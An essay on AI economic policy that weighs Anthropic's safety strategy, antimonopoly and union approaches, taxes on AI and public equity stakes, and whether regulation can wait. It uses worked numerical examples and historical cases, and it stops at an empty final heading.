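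More than 1,000 people had signed the text by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The head of the Authors Guild and several novelists also signed, although the text does not mention copyright. The list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is little guide to how many signatories want binding oversight, because the text does not call for any particular law.

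Anthropic defends building frontier AI on the grounds that someone will build it anyway and that a careful company can change how others behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He believes the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the market, but admits that leading speeds up the whole field. He thinks stopping would deprive people of medical and other benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build the technology first.

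He can point to decisions that cost money. Anthropic held back Mythos, backed California's safety law when regulation was unpopular in the industry, and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). A company that only wanted to look safe could have done so for less money.

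Critics reply that Anthropic stops making sacrifices when its lead is at stake. Calvin cites its $500 billion in compute deals, its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and the pause commitment it gave up. In a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei calls the compute and research spending ordinary business and says the policy change was needed for flexibility. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone, just as it can support a carbon tax and still burn gas. But that reasoning justifies keeping up with rivals, and Anthropic can justify leading them only if the race to the top works.

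There is little evidence on whether Anthropic's example has influenced other developers. Amodei notes that the White House's September accord with developers encouraged outside evaluators inside AI companies, soon after Anthropic had committed to them. But Axios reported in July that companies had retreated from earlier safety pledges. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, Anthropic came first with a C+ and three companies failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic looks more careful than its rivals by this measure, but the ranking cannot show whether they would have been worse or slower without its example.

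The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all favour Anthropic. He doubts that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay would stay independent, because many would soon want a job there. He argues that bank supervisors can do similar work because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. This objection is strong against the voluntary scheme but weaker against the law Anthropic proposed in June, which could include shared funding for evaluators, random assignment to companies and a waiting period before an evaluator joins one.

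Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, is harder for the company to explain. In June it had said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that law covered. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill had good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. Karpf would rather not let developers shape the rules at all, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

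## The case for changing who owns and who bargains

Safety rules like those Anthropic proposes would not change who owns AI, and an employer could still replace half its staff with an approved model. Some reformers therefore start with ownership and bargaining power. They include scholars of monopoly law, economists who want AI to make workers more valuable, creators' organisations and the AFL-CIO, a union federation representing nearly 15 million Americans (Axios, *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, 2025).

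Their approach is predistribution. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that relying on taxes afterwards is politically risky, because once companies have grown powerful, they may use their influence to prevent redistribution.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the economic model behind much of this case. It divides production into tasks, such as designing a phone, assembling it and checking its quality. Each task goes to people or to capital (machines and software), depending on which can do it more cheaply. Older models assumed that technology only makes workers or machines more productive, but in this model it can also change which of them does the work.

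In a hypothetical economy, ten tasks each receive a tenth of all spending. People do six and machines do four, so workers receive 60 of an output worth 100. A new machine then takes over one of the workers' tasks, and they lose the 10 they earned from it. But the machine is cheaper, so the economy produces more, and spending grows on the five tasks people still do. If output rises to 130, each of those tasks pays 13 instead of 10, and workers' total pay rises to 65. If output rises only to 110, each pays 11 and total pay drops to 55. Workers as a group break even at 120. In all these cases, labour's share falls from 60% to 50%.

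Now suppose the technology also creates a new task for people, which replaces one of the tasks machines used to do, so that people again do six tasks out of ten. Even if output stays at 130, pay rises to 78 and labour's share returns to 60%.

| Invented example | Tasks done by people | Output | Total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 of 10 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Automation, small productivity gain | 5 of 10 | 110 | 55 | 50% |
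| Automation, large productivity gain | 5 of 10 | 130 | 65 | 50% |
| Large gain plus a new task for people | 6 of 10 | 130 | 78 | 60% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this last step the reinstatement effect. It offsets the displacement effect, the loss to workers when machines take over their tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a more elaborate model, in which the change in wages equals a productivity effect minus a displacement effect. Under its main assumptions the productivity effect is larger, so wages rise even as income shifts towards capital. If AI can substitute perfectly for labour, wages fall.

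The model fits American experience reasonably well. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born abroad, and tracked their wages from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person by 8.2%. When new work added 10% to a group's tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons between groups don't show whether automation made workers as a whole poorer, because one group's wages can fall relative to another's while both groups gain from cheaper goods.

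Over a longer period, new tasks seem to have kept automation from displacing labour. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, point out that labour's share in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite rapid mechanisation. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. The balance between new tasks and automation has been worse since about 1980, above all in manufacturing, where labour's share of value added fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Much of the new work has also been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree, so the dismissed call-centre workers might gain little from it.

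### Technology as a choice

The number of new tasks depends partly on what companies decide to build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions that untrained people can follow, so an airline no longer has to pay for trained mechanics. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic and helps her with rare faults she couldn't solve alone. This makes her training more useful, though the tool may also help junior mechanics compete with her. The third prepares mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field where they would have almost no competition.

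An employer may prefer a tool that makes skill unnecessary even when it leaves the economy poorer. Suppose a company's workers produce 100 and earn 60, of which 15 is rent, or pay above what they could earn elsewhere. A tool that makes them easy to replace lowers output to 95 but lets the company cut pay to 45. Profit rises from 40 to 50, workers lose 15 and total income falls by 5. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents.

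They think other incentives also favour automation. The US taxes companies more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to automate the work. Leading developers already sell automation to businesses, and many of their researchers want to build machines that exceed all human abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, also influence the direction of research. If a benchmark measures only what a model can do alone, developers have little reason to make the model a better assistant.

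This theory is stronger than the evidence that companies are building the wrong kind of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation and how much to new tasks, and they rely partly on anecdotes. They are more persuasive about how a government could shift the balance. It could tax hiring and software equally, and it could use its purchasing power, since public insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. If Medicare paid for treatment by nurses who use AI to handle harder cases, developers would have a reason to build tools for nurses.

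Unions want a say in AI before it reaches the workplace. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for workers to have input during research, development and deployment, as well as at the bargaining table. At the call centre, staff could press for software that helps them solve harder problems, and then bargain over the savings. If they were consulted only after the owner had bought a system to replace them, they could negotiate little more than severance pay.

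### Moving rent along the chain

Bargaining with an employer does not affect the rents of cloud owners and AI developers. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to *From open internet to open intelligence* (Tom Wheeler, Brookings, 2026). *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes reviving rules that the United States developed for railways, telephone networks and other utilities. These rules would limit what companies could do before any harm occurred, whereas antitrust cases usually punish them afterwards.

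One such rule is structural separation, which would bar a cloud company from also selling AI models. A cloud owner with its own model can charge rival developers more or give them worse service, and so win over their customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 dealt with a similar conflict by forbidding railways to carry most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. An equally strict rule for AI might force Microsoft to choose between hosting OpenAI's models and owning shares in OpenAI. Rival developers would gain, and so would customers if those developers then competed on price. But the cloud owner could still charge every developer a high price, so separation alone would leave much of its rent in place.

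A duty to serve all customers on equal terms would let the cloud owner keep its own AI model but require it to publish its prices and charge everyone the same. Suppose it rents chips to a large developer for $2 an hour and to a start-up for $3, and the large developer uses four times as many hours. A single price of $2.20 would bring in the same revenue, so the start-up would save 80 cents an hour entirely at the large developer's expense. To reduce the cloud owner's excess profit, a regulator would have to cap the price, and if the cap were too low the owner would build fewer data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman also consider equal treatment harder to enforce than separation, because officials must examine individual prices and customers may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

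Wheeler particularly worries about bundling, preferential access and long-term tie-ins. If a developer agrees to buy all its compute from one cloud company for five years, rival clouds can't bid for its business. Limits on exclusive deals would let the developer look for a better offer. That would move rent from the cloud owner to the developer, and on to customers if developers compete. But long commitments, such as Anthropic's, help pay for new data centres, because lenders take less risk when a tenant has already signed.

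Customers can also find it hard to leave a model. Wheeler cites a finding that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. He attributes this to lock-in, but some customers may think the closed models are better. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common technical interface that would let a company move its software between developers' models without rewriting it. Developers would then have less power to raise prices for existing customers.

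Finally, a government could provide computing. A public cloud with modest prices would give customers an alternative and put pressure on private providers to lower their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman insist that it be truly public, because a programme that only rented capacity from the largest cloud companies would pass taxpayers' money to them. The purpose of such a programme can also change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how a planned national research resource was first meant as a counterweight to the largest companies, until the Biden administration recast it as a project for national competitiveness. A cooperative cloud, owned and used by universities and non-profits, could instead return any surplus to its members.

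All these measures could fail if rent moved to the next bottleneck. Sitaraman notes that Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. If cloud owners had to charge less while chips remained scarce, these suppliers might still collect as much as before. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore require chip makers to serve customers equally during a shortage. That would share out the chips more fairly, but it would not lower their price.

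### Conflicts among the allies

Copyright divides these reformers most clearly. The AFL-CIO's principles include protecting it, according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”*. Hollywood screenwriters had welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but they resisted AI because it threatened to devalue their skill, and that resistance contributed to a long strike in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to protect creators, and also employees whose work their employer uses to train a replacement.

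Researchers and small developers want data to be easier to use. Narechania and Sitaraman propose opening commercial data collections to model builders on equal terms and creating more public datasets. Wheeler warns that exclusionary licences protect incumbents. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines ways for communities to own and manage data together. It draws on the legal scholar James Boyle, who compared the expansion of intellectual property to the fencing-off of common land.

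In the earlier example, a newspaper group licensed its archive for $20 million, which a small developer couldn't afford. A compromise would make developers pay but forbid the group to grant any of them an exclusive licence. The group would lose whatever extra a buyer would pay for exclusivity, and the price might still be too high for a university.

Unions and antimonopoly scholars may also want different things. If competition halved the price of AI, a call centre owner would have more reason to replace staff with it. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that weaker incumbents would leave room for developers who want to build tools for workers. That could happen, but if most employers want to cut their wage bill, a competitive market will give them cheaper ways to do so.

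Workers also disagree among themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues would relax professional licensing so that nurses using AI could do some of the work of doctors, and paralegals some of the work of lawyers. Patients and nurses might gain, while doctors would face more competition. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades.

### Would growth suffer?

Supporters of fast building object that such rules would slow growth that could help everyone. In the ten-task economy, if a government blocked the machine that raises output to 130, labour's share would stay at 60%, but workers would earn 60 instead of 65. Cloud companies might invest less if they could no longer use their data centres to sell their own models. New rules also may not weaken incumbents. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise often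 let incumbents help write the rules.

The economists reply that they want to change the direction of technology, not stop it. The new task in the example raises workers' pay to 78 without reducing output. In *The Wrong Kind of AI*, Acemoglu and Restrepo blame the emphasis on automation for both slower productivity growth and weak demand for labour. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, rejects a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights, The Stand reports.

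Shifting income towards workers may still reduce long-run output. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. Long-run output is somewhat lower in the second case because income shifts to households that save less, which leaves less to invest.

The economists' reply works best against automation that mainly moves rent from workers to owners, as in the example where output fell to 95. It is weaker against automation that greatly raises productivity, which workers might regret blocking. Officials would also struggle to tell good tools from bad ones by their design. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They suspect that the technology is much the same and that the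 employers' aims differ. This is a reason to prefer equal taxes and stronger bargaining rights, neither of which requires officials to choose the tools.

The biggest uncertainty is whether people will be better than machines at the new tasks. In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues judged that AI was not ready to automate most expert work and that machines able to replace human expertise altogether were a long way off. AI has advanced quickly since then, as Claude's role in Anthropic's own research suggests. If AI can do new work as soon as someone thinks of it, new tasks will no longer restore labour's share, and workers will have little to bargain with. Ownership would then matter much more than bargaining, because shares and other assets would still pay an income to people whose work had lost its value.

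## The case for sharing the gains through taxes and public ownership

Some economists and politicians, and to a degree the leading developers, care more about taxes and public ownership than about rules on compute, copyright or jobs. They would let AI raise output as far as it can and then share the proceeds.

In the ten-task economy described earlier, a new machine raised output from 100 to 130, and workers and owners received 65 each. If the government taxed owners 13 and gave the money to workers, workers would have 78, as much as they would earn if somebody had invented a new task for them. If the machine raised output only to 110, each side would receive 55. A transfer of 5 would then restore workers' old income of 60 and leave owners with 50, still more than their old 40. A transfer can protect workers' income and leave owners better off whenever AI raises total output, provided that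 the tax does little damage to output and the government actually makes the payment.

Taxes can also fund payments to people whom the four decisions miss. Licence fees go to copyright owners, and union contracts cover people who still have their jobs. A payment to every adult would reach the 40 dismissed call-centre workers and someone who left work years ago to care for a parent. If a new rule on cloud companies moved rent to chip makers, a general tax on profits would still collect some of it, at least from companies in the same country.

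### What each tax would discourage

Governments now rely heavily on taxing labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such taxes could raise. With *s* for labour's share of income and *e* for how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls:

largest labour-tax revenue / output = *s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

If *e* is 0.5 and labour's share is 50%, a tax on labour can raise at most 40% of output, well above the 25% that American governments collect from all taxes. If labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax on labour could raise 25% of output. The United States is a long way from that point, and by then output might have grown enough that revenue in dollars had not fallen. But governments would need other taxes to keep collecting the same share of output.

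One obvious option is to tax capital income, such as profits, dividends and gains on shares. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and companies in place of payroll taxes, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*. Korinek and Lockwood object that taxing capital income discourages saving. Suppose someone invests $100 at 5% a year and the government takes 30% of the return. After one year she has $103.50 instead of $105, but after thirty years she has $281 instead of $432. People who expect that may save less, which leaves less money for new machines and data centres. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, by contrast, recommend taxing capital income without exempting ordinary returns.

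A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. If it adds 25% to prices, a shareholder with $1 million can buy goods worth $800,000 before tax. She has in effect lost a fifth of her wealth, and she can't reduce the loss by saving less. Korinek and Lockwood would make this the main tax in a period when AI does most of the work but people still do most of the spending. They would return some of the money as an equal payment to everyone, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. Replacing all current American taxes would take a rate of about 37.5%, high enough to make evasion attractive. Retired people who had saved out of taxed wages would also be taxed again when they spent their savings. The United States is the only G7 country without a national value-added tax, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic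 impact* (2025), so it would have to build the system almost from scratch.

In theory, taxing rent, the return above what investors require, does the least harm, because the owner would have gone ahead without it. One method lets companies deduct their whole investment at once. Suppose investors require 5%, the tax rate is 30%, and a project costs $100 and pays $105 a year later. The company saves $30 in tax now and pays $31.50 next year, which is the same $30 with interest. The government gains nothing because there was no rent. If the project pays $150 instead, the rent is $45. The tax is also $45, and subtracting the $31.50 leaves the government with $13.50, or 30% of the rent.

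The method works only if the government also refunds 30% of losses. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, the company's refund would have been roughly $6 billion. Norway taxes oil profits in a similar way, at a combined rate of 78%, and shares in oil companies' losses. But unlike an oil field, an AI developer's software and some of its profits can be moved abroad. Rent is also hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

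Taxes on AI use are easier to explain to voters. Under the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, a large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was more. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas like housing construction and child care. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year under the 3% rate, or $7.50 per American adult. If it couldn't pass the tax on to customers, it would lose more than a quarter of its adjusted operating profit.

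Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, and exempt business use. Taxing a law firm's drafting tool, for example, makes legal work more expensive and may lead the firm to keep a slower method. The bill's sponsors want some of that effect. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Representative Greg Casar's office argues that the tax would help cancel the tax break companies get for automating a job. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) gives this some support, since taxing AI becomes worthwhile in its model once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. The unemployment trigger is harder to defend, because an ordinary recession would raise the tax too. Open-weight models would also be hard to cover, because a company that ran one itself would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce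 costs, and tax inspectors would have to check whether it had.

A compute tax would fall on chips or data centres instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for something close to this, a tax on AI companies based partly on their data centres' energy use. In the earlier chain of payments, equipment makers received $12 of each $100 that the law firm spent, so a 10% tax on equipment would add about $1.20 to each $100. The increase is small, but a laboratory would owe the tax on chips for drug research years before it had anything to sell, and developers could build abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would keep compute taxes mainly for a more distant economy, in which AI systems reinvest nearly everything they produce and people's spending is too small a base to tax. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about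 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

### A public stake in AI companies

The government could also own shares, usually through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf. Korinek and Lockwood like that the shares would act as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but most people still have their wages. If AI replaces much of the workforce, the shares should be worth far more just as revenue from wage taxes falls.

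Politicians of very different views have taken up the idea of public stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would compel AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give up half their equity, through a one-time 50% tax payable in stock.

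At Anthropic's first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion, one per cent of the company was worth $17.5 billion, or about $65 for each of roughly 270 million American adults.

| Public stake in Anthropic | Value | Per US adult | Yearly income per adult at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17.5 billion | $65 | $2.60 |
| 5% (Altman's figure) | $87.5 billion | $320 | $13 |
| 10% | $175 billion | $650 | $26 |
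| 50% (Sanders's figure) | $875 billion | $3,200 | $130 |

At the same return, a 10% stake would pay each adult $1,000 a year only if the companies in the fund were worth about $67 trillion in total, roughly twice the yearly national income of the United States.

The table covers only one company, while much of the income from AI goes to chip makers, cloud owners and businesses that use the models. It also leaves out lower prices, higher wages and the taxes these companies already pay, and it assumes that the share price holds. If the government bought 10% at the market price, it would first have to raise $175 billion, and taxpayers would gain only if the shares returned more than the cost of borrowing. If it took the shares without paying, existing owners would lose what the public gained, and those owners include staff and may include people's pension funds.

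Even the 4% is more than Anthropic could pay today, and the Sanders plan is more ambitious. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per person, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). It could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from dividends. Paying 5% on the public's half of Anthropic would require the company to distribute nearly $88 billion a year to all its shareholders, but its revenue is running at about $67 billion a year. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

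In theory, a levy on existing capital does no damage if nobody expected it and nobody expects another. Korinek and Lockwood think such levies are impractical, because investors can call them expropriation and have no reason to trust that the government will stop at one. Investors who saw a one-in-five chance of a second 50% levy would value a new data centre a tenth lower before building it. The Congressional Research Service also warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

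Sanders wants voting shares so that the public can block harmful decisions, including ones that would lead to widespread job loss. But ownership gives the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. If a safety order cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, a fund that owned half the company would lose about $44 billion, and everyone expecting a dividend would have reason to object. A fund that held non-voting shares across the whole economy would have less of a conflict of interest, and would also collect gains from AI that go to other industries.

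### Would the promise be kept?

Much of this plan depends on people later sharing money they do not yet have. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that they would be impossible without economically transformative advances in AI. Signing early is cheap because such profits are unlikely. If the clause applied only to profits above $1 trillion a year, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit would have to grow more than a hundredfold before the company owed anything. By then, paying would cost it far more, and it could reduce the bill by reinvesting its income. The 5% of its stock that Anthropic has already put into a public benefit fund is a firmer commitment, because the company has given up the shares.

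Governments are postponing the decision too, with some encouragement from developers. Anthropic's economic framework, published in June 2026, proposes different policies for three levels of unemployment. At around 5%, people could hold AI shares in existing capital accounts, which are now limited to index funds. At 10%, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance. New taxes, sovereign wealth funds and wider equity sharing would come only if unemployment became unprecedented. Waiting avoids taxing an industry for harm it may never cause, but workers would then have to negotiate the most contentious measures when they have the least bargaining power.

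In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain why that bargain might fail. They compare AI with oil in states that live on resource income. Such states often neglect their people because the money arrives whether or not the people are healthy and educated. Most other governments gain financially from looking after workers. If a state spends $10,000 on extra schooling that raises someone's lifetime earnings by $60,000, and collects a quarter of the increase in tax, it gets $15,000 back. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, the state gets back $5,000 and loses money on the schooling. Companies that no longer need workers also have less reason to train them, and those workers can't win much by striking.

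New taxes alone do not restore the state's incentive to support its people. If people live on public payments, a consumption tax only recovers part of the state's own money, so it does not make the state depend on them again. A government that cared only about its budget would do better to stop paying.

Real governments care about other things, and Norway is the best example. It puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, more than $300,000 per resident. Since 2001 its governments have followed a guideline that limits what they spend from the fund, over time, to its expected return, currently set at 3% a year. Parliament could change the guideline by a simple majority, yet parties of left and right have largely kept to it, and Norway still spends heavily on schools and health care. But it was a stable democracy with strong unions long before it found oil, and most Norwegian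 adults still work. Norway shows that a state can share a windfall for decades, but not what happens when people's work is no longer needed.

Pensioners are a closer test. Most retired Americans contribute little to production and couldn't hurt the economy by going on strike, yet Social Security and Medicare are among the largest federal programmes, and politicians who propose cuts expect to lose votes. If AI put a large part of the electorate out of work, that group could be even harder to ignore, though pensioners have the advantage that people feel they earned their benefits through past work. This is a strong reply to Drago and Laine where elections are free, but not in autocracies, where the ability to stop work is often the only power people have.

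Voters don't always protect a dividend. Alaska has paid residents a share of its oil fund's earnings every year since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto because Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. A national AI fund would be safer if the law protected the payout as strongly as the capital, or if people held the shares in their own names. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials have discussed a version of the second option, which would put AI shares in the government's "Trump Accounts" for children. It is harder for a government to take money from personal accounts, although some owners would sell early and have nothing left when they needed the income.

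Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is somewhat encouraged that governments responded to major economic shifts in the past, though sometimes belatedly, by creating the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added tax. But the economy still needed most people's labour then. Sharing the gains later therefore seems a reasonable bet in an established democracy, and a safer one if the fund and the tax exist before people need them.

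### Countries without AI companies to tax

Neither Norway's example nor the vote helps people whose government has no large AI company to tax. In the Philippines, call centres employ more than a million people, many of whom serve American customers. If an American bank replaces a Filipino team with AI, the bank keeps the saving, an American developer receives the subscription fee, and the US government taxes both. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them. It can tax AI subscriptions sold to its residents, but they would probably pay much of that tax themselves, and the tax would raise nothing from the bank.

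*Democratising AI* (2023) gives several aims for sharing AI profits, including avoiding a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag. The windfall clause could help with this, since its donations are meant for humanity as a whole, but it is voluntary. A government with enough money can also buy shares in foreign developers on the market, as Norway does with companies around the world. Britain set aside £500 million in 2026 for a fund to support domestic AI start-ups. That would have bought about 0.04% of Anthropic at its first-day value. The American proposals offer other countries nothing comparable. Sanders's fund would pay dividends to Americans, and workers abroad, such as those in Filipino call centres, cannot vote for the senators who would decide whether to share them.

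## Can the decisions wait?

Scott Kupor, of the White House task force, fears that a fixed AI law would soon be out of date. Ganesh Sitaraman, the antimonopoly scholar, fears that a postponed law would never pass, because AI companies would by then be strong enough to stop it. David Collingridge described both problems in a 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can steer it easily but don't know enough about its effects to steer it well. Once the effects are clear, industries depend on it and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the damage from crashes and exhaust fumes, cities depended on cars.

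Collingridge's dilemma is that by the time a technology's effects are clear, the technology is hard to control. Whether the four decisions on AI can wait depends on how quickly each becomes difficult to reverse and how much governments would learn by waiting.

### How choices harden

The largest commitments are financial. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, about a tenth of a year's US national income. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, splits Bloomberg's total into $1.3 trillion of future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is rough because the companies report differently and some of the money will go on content or consumer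 hardware. According to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), a Chinese financial report, Oracle had signed $260 billion of leases that start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and last 15 to 19 years, so some will run well into the 2040s.

A government can change the rules on who may use a data centre's computers after a company has leased the building, but doing so then causes larger losses and more opposition. Suppose a cloud company owes $100 million a year in rent on a data centre that earns $120 million after other costs, and a new rule on access for start-ups would cut those earnings to $90 million. If the rule comes before the lease, the company can offer the landlord less or rent a smaller building. If the company has already signed, it loses $10 million a year until the lease ends, and its lenders may lose money too. The government will then face demands to weaken the rule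 or pay compensation.

Decisions about chips are much easier to revisit than decisions about sites and power. Companies usually replace chips after five or six years, so most of the hardware in use today will be gone by 2036, and each round of replacement gives governments another chance to set conditions. Companies keep sites and grid connections for longer, so a start-up may well be able to buy chips in 2032, but not a grid connection that a hyperscaler has held since 2027.

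Court rulings also become harder to reverse over time, because later courts usually follow them and companies sign contracts that rely on them. The copyright appeals now pending could settle for years whether developers must pay for training data. But fair use is part of a statute, so Congress could change the result with an ordinary law, which it could not do to a Supreme Court ruling based on the Constitution. Copyright owners have less time than Congress, because US law generally gives them three years to sue over an infringement. A novelist who waits for other cases to be decided may lose the right to sue.

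Congress can also make a choice hard to reverse by barring states from making their own. A proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws would lapse unless Congress renewed it, but an earlier temporary ban became permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. By then, letting it lapse would have visibly raised people's bills. The case shows that an expiry date is weak protection when only those who benefit are organised, though one case can't show that every freeze will last.

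Finally, wealth made from AI can pay for politics. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 created a public market for the shares held by its founders, staff and early investors. The company's first-day value was 17,500 times the $100 million that launched Leading the Future. Not all of the new wealth will be spent opposing regulation, and Anthropic has funded a network that supports it. The effect on ordinary savers may matter more widely, because as pension and index funds buy the shares, a rule that lowers developers' profits will also lower the retirement savings of people who have never thought about AI policy.

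### Two late corrections

Governments have reversed entrenched arrangements before. In the early 1880s Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, but the Supreme Court did not break up the company until 1911.

The delay may have cost consumers less than one would expect. Kerosene had become much cheaper during Standard's rise, though it might have become cheaper still with more competition. New companies had also cut Standard's share of refining to under two-thirds before the break-up. The refiners Standard had bought cheaply or driven out of business got nothing back. The break-up changed who could compete in future, but Standard's shareholders kept what they had made. They received stakes in all 34 successor companies, just as the car was creating a huge market for petrol. John D. Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million to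 $900 million in two years, according to his biographer Ron Chernow.

Regulating working hours took even longer. New York limited bakers to 60 hours a week in 1895, and the Supreme Court struck the limit down ten years later as a violation of the freedom to make contracts. It struck down a federal law against child labour in 1918 and a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC, in 1923. The Court changed course only in 1937. A year later, Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required extra pay beyond 44 hours a week (40 from 1940) and banned most child labour in the industries it covered.

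Some workers won shorter hours without the law. The average week in manufacturing fell from nearly 60 hours in 1900 to about 50 in the 1920s, because of unions, rising productivity and employers' need for staff. Delay hurt people who couldn't bargain, above all children. The 1910 census counted about two million workers aged 10 to 15, and later laws couldn't restore the schooling they had missed. Even in 1938 Congress left out farm and domestic workers, partly to win Southern votes, and most farm workers still have no federal right to overtime pay.

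These examples include only corrections that eventually happened, so they make waiting look safer than it is. The corrections took between two and four decades, but some forecasters think AI could overtake human experts within two years.

### The case for hurry

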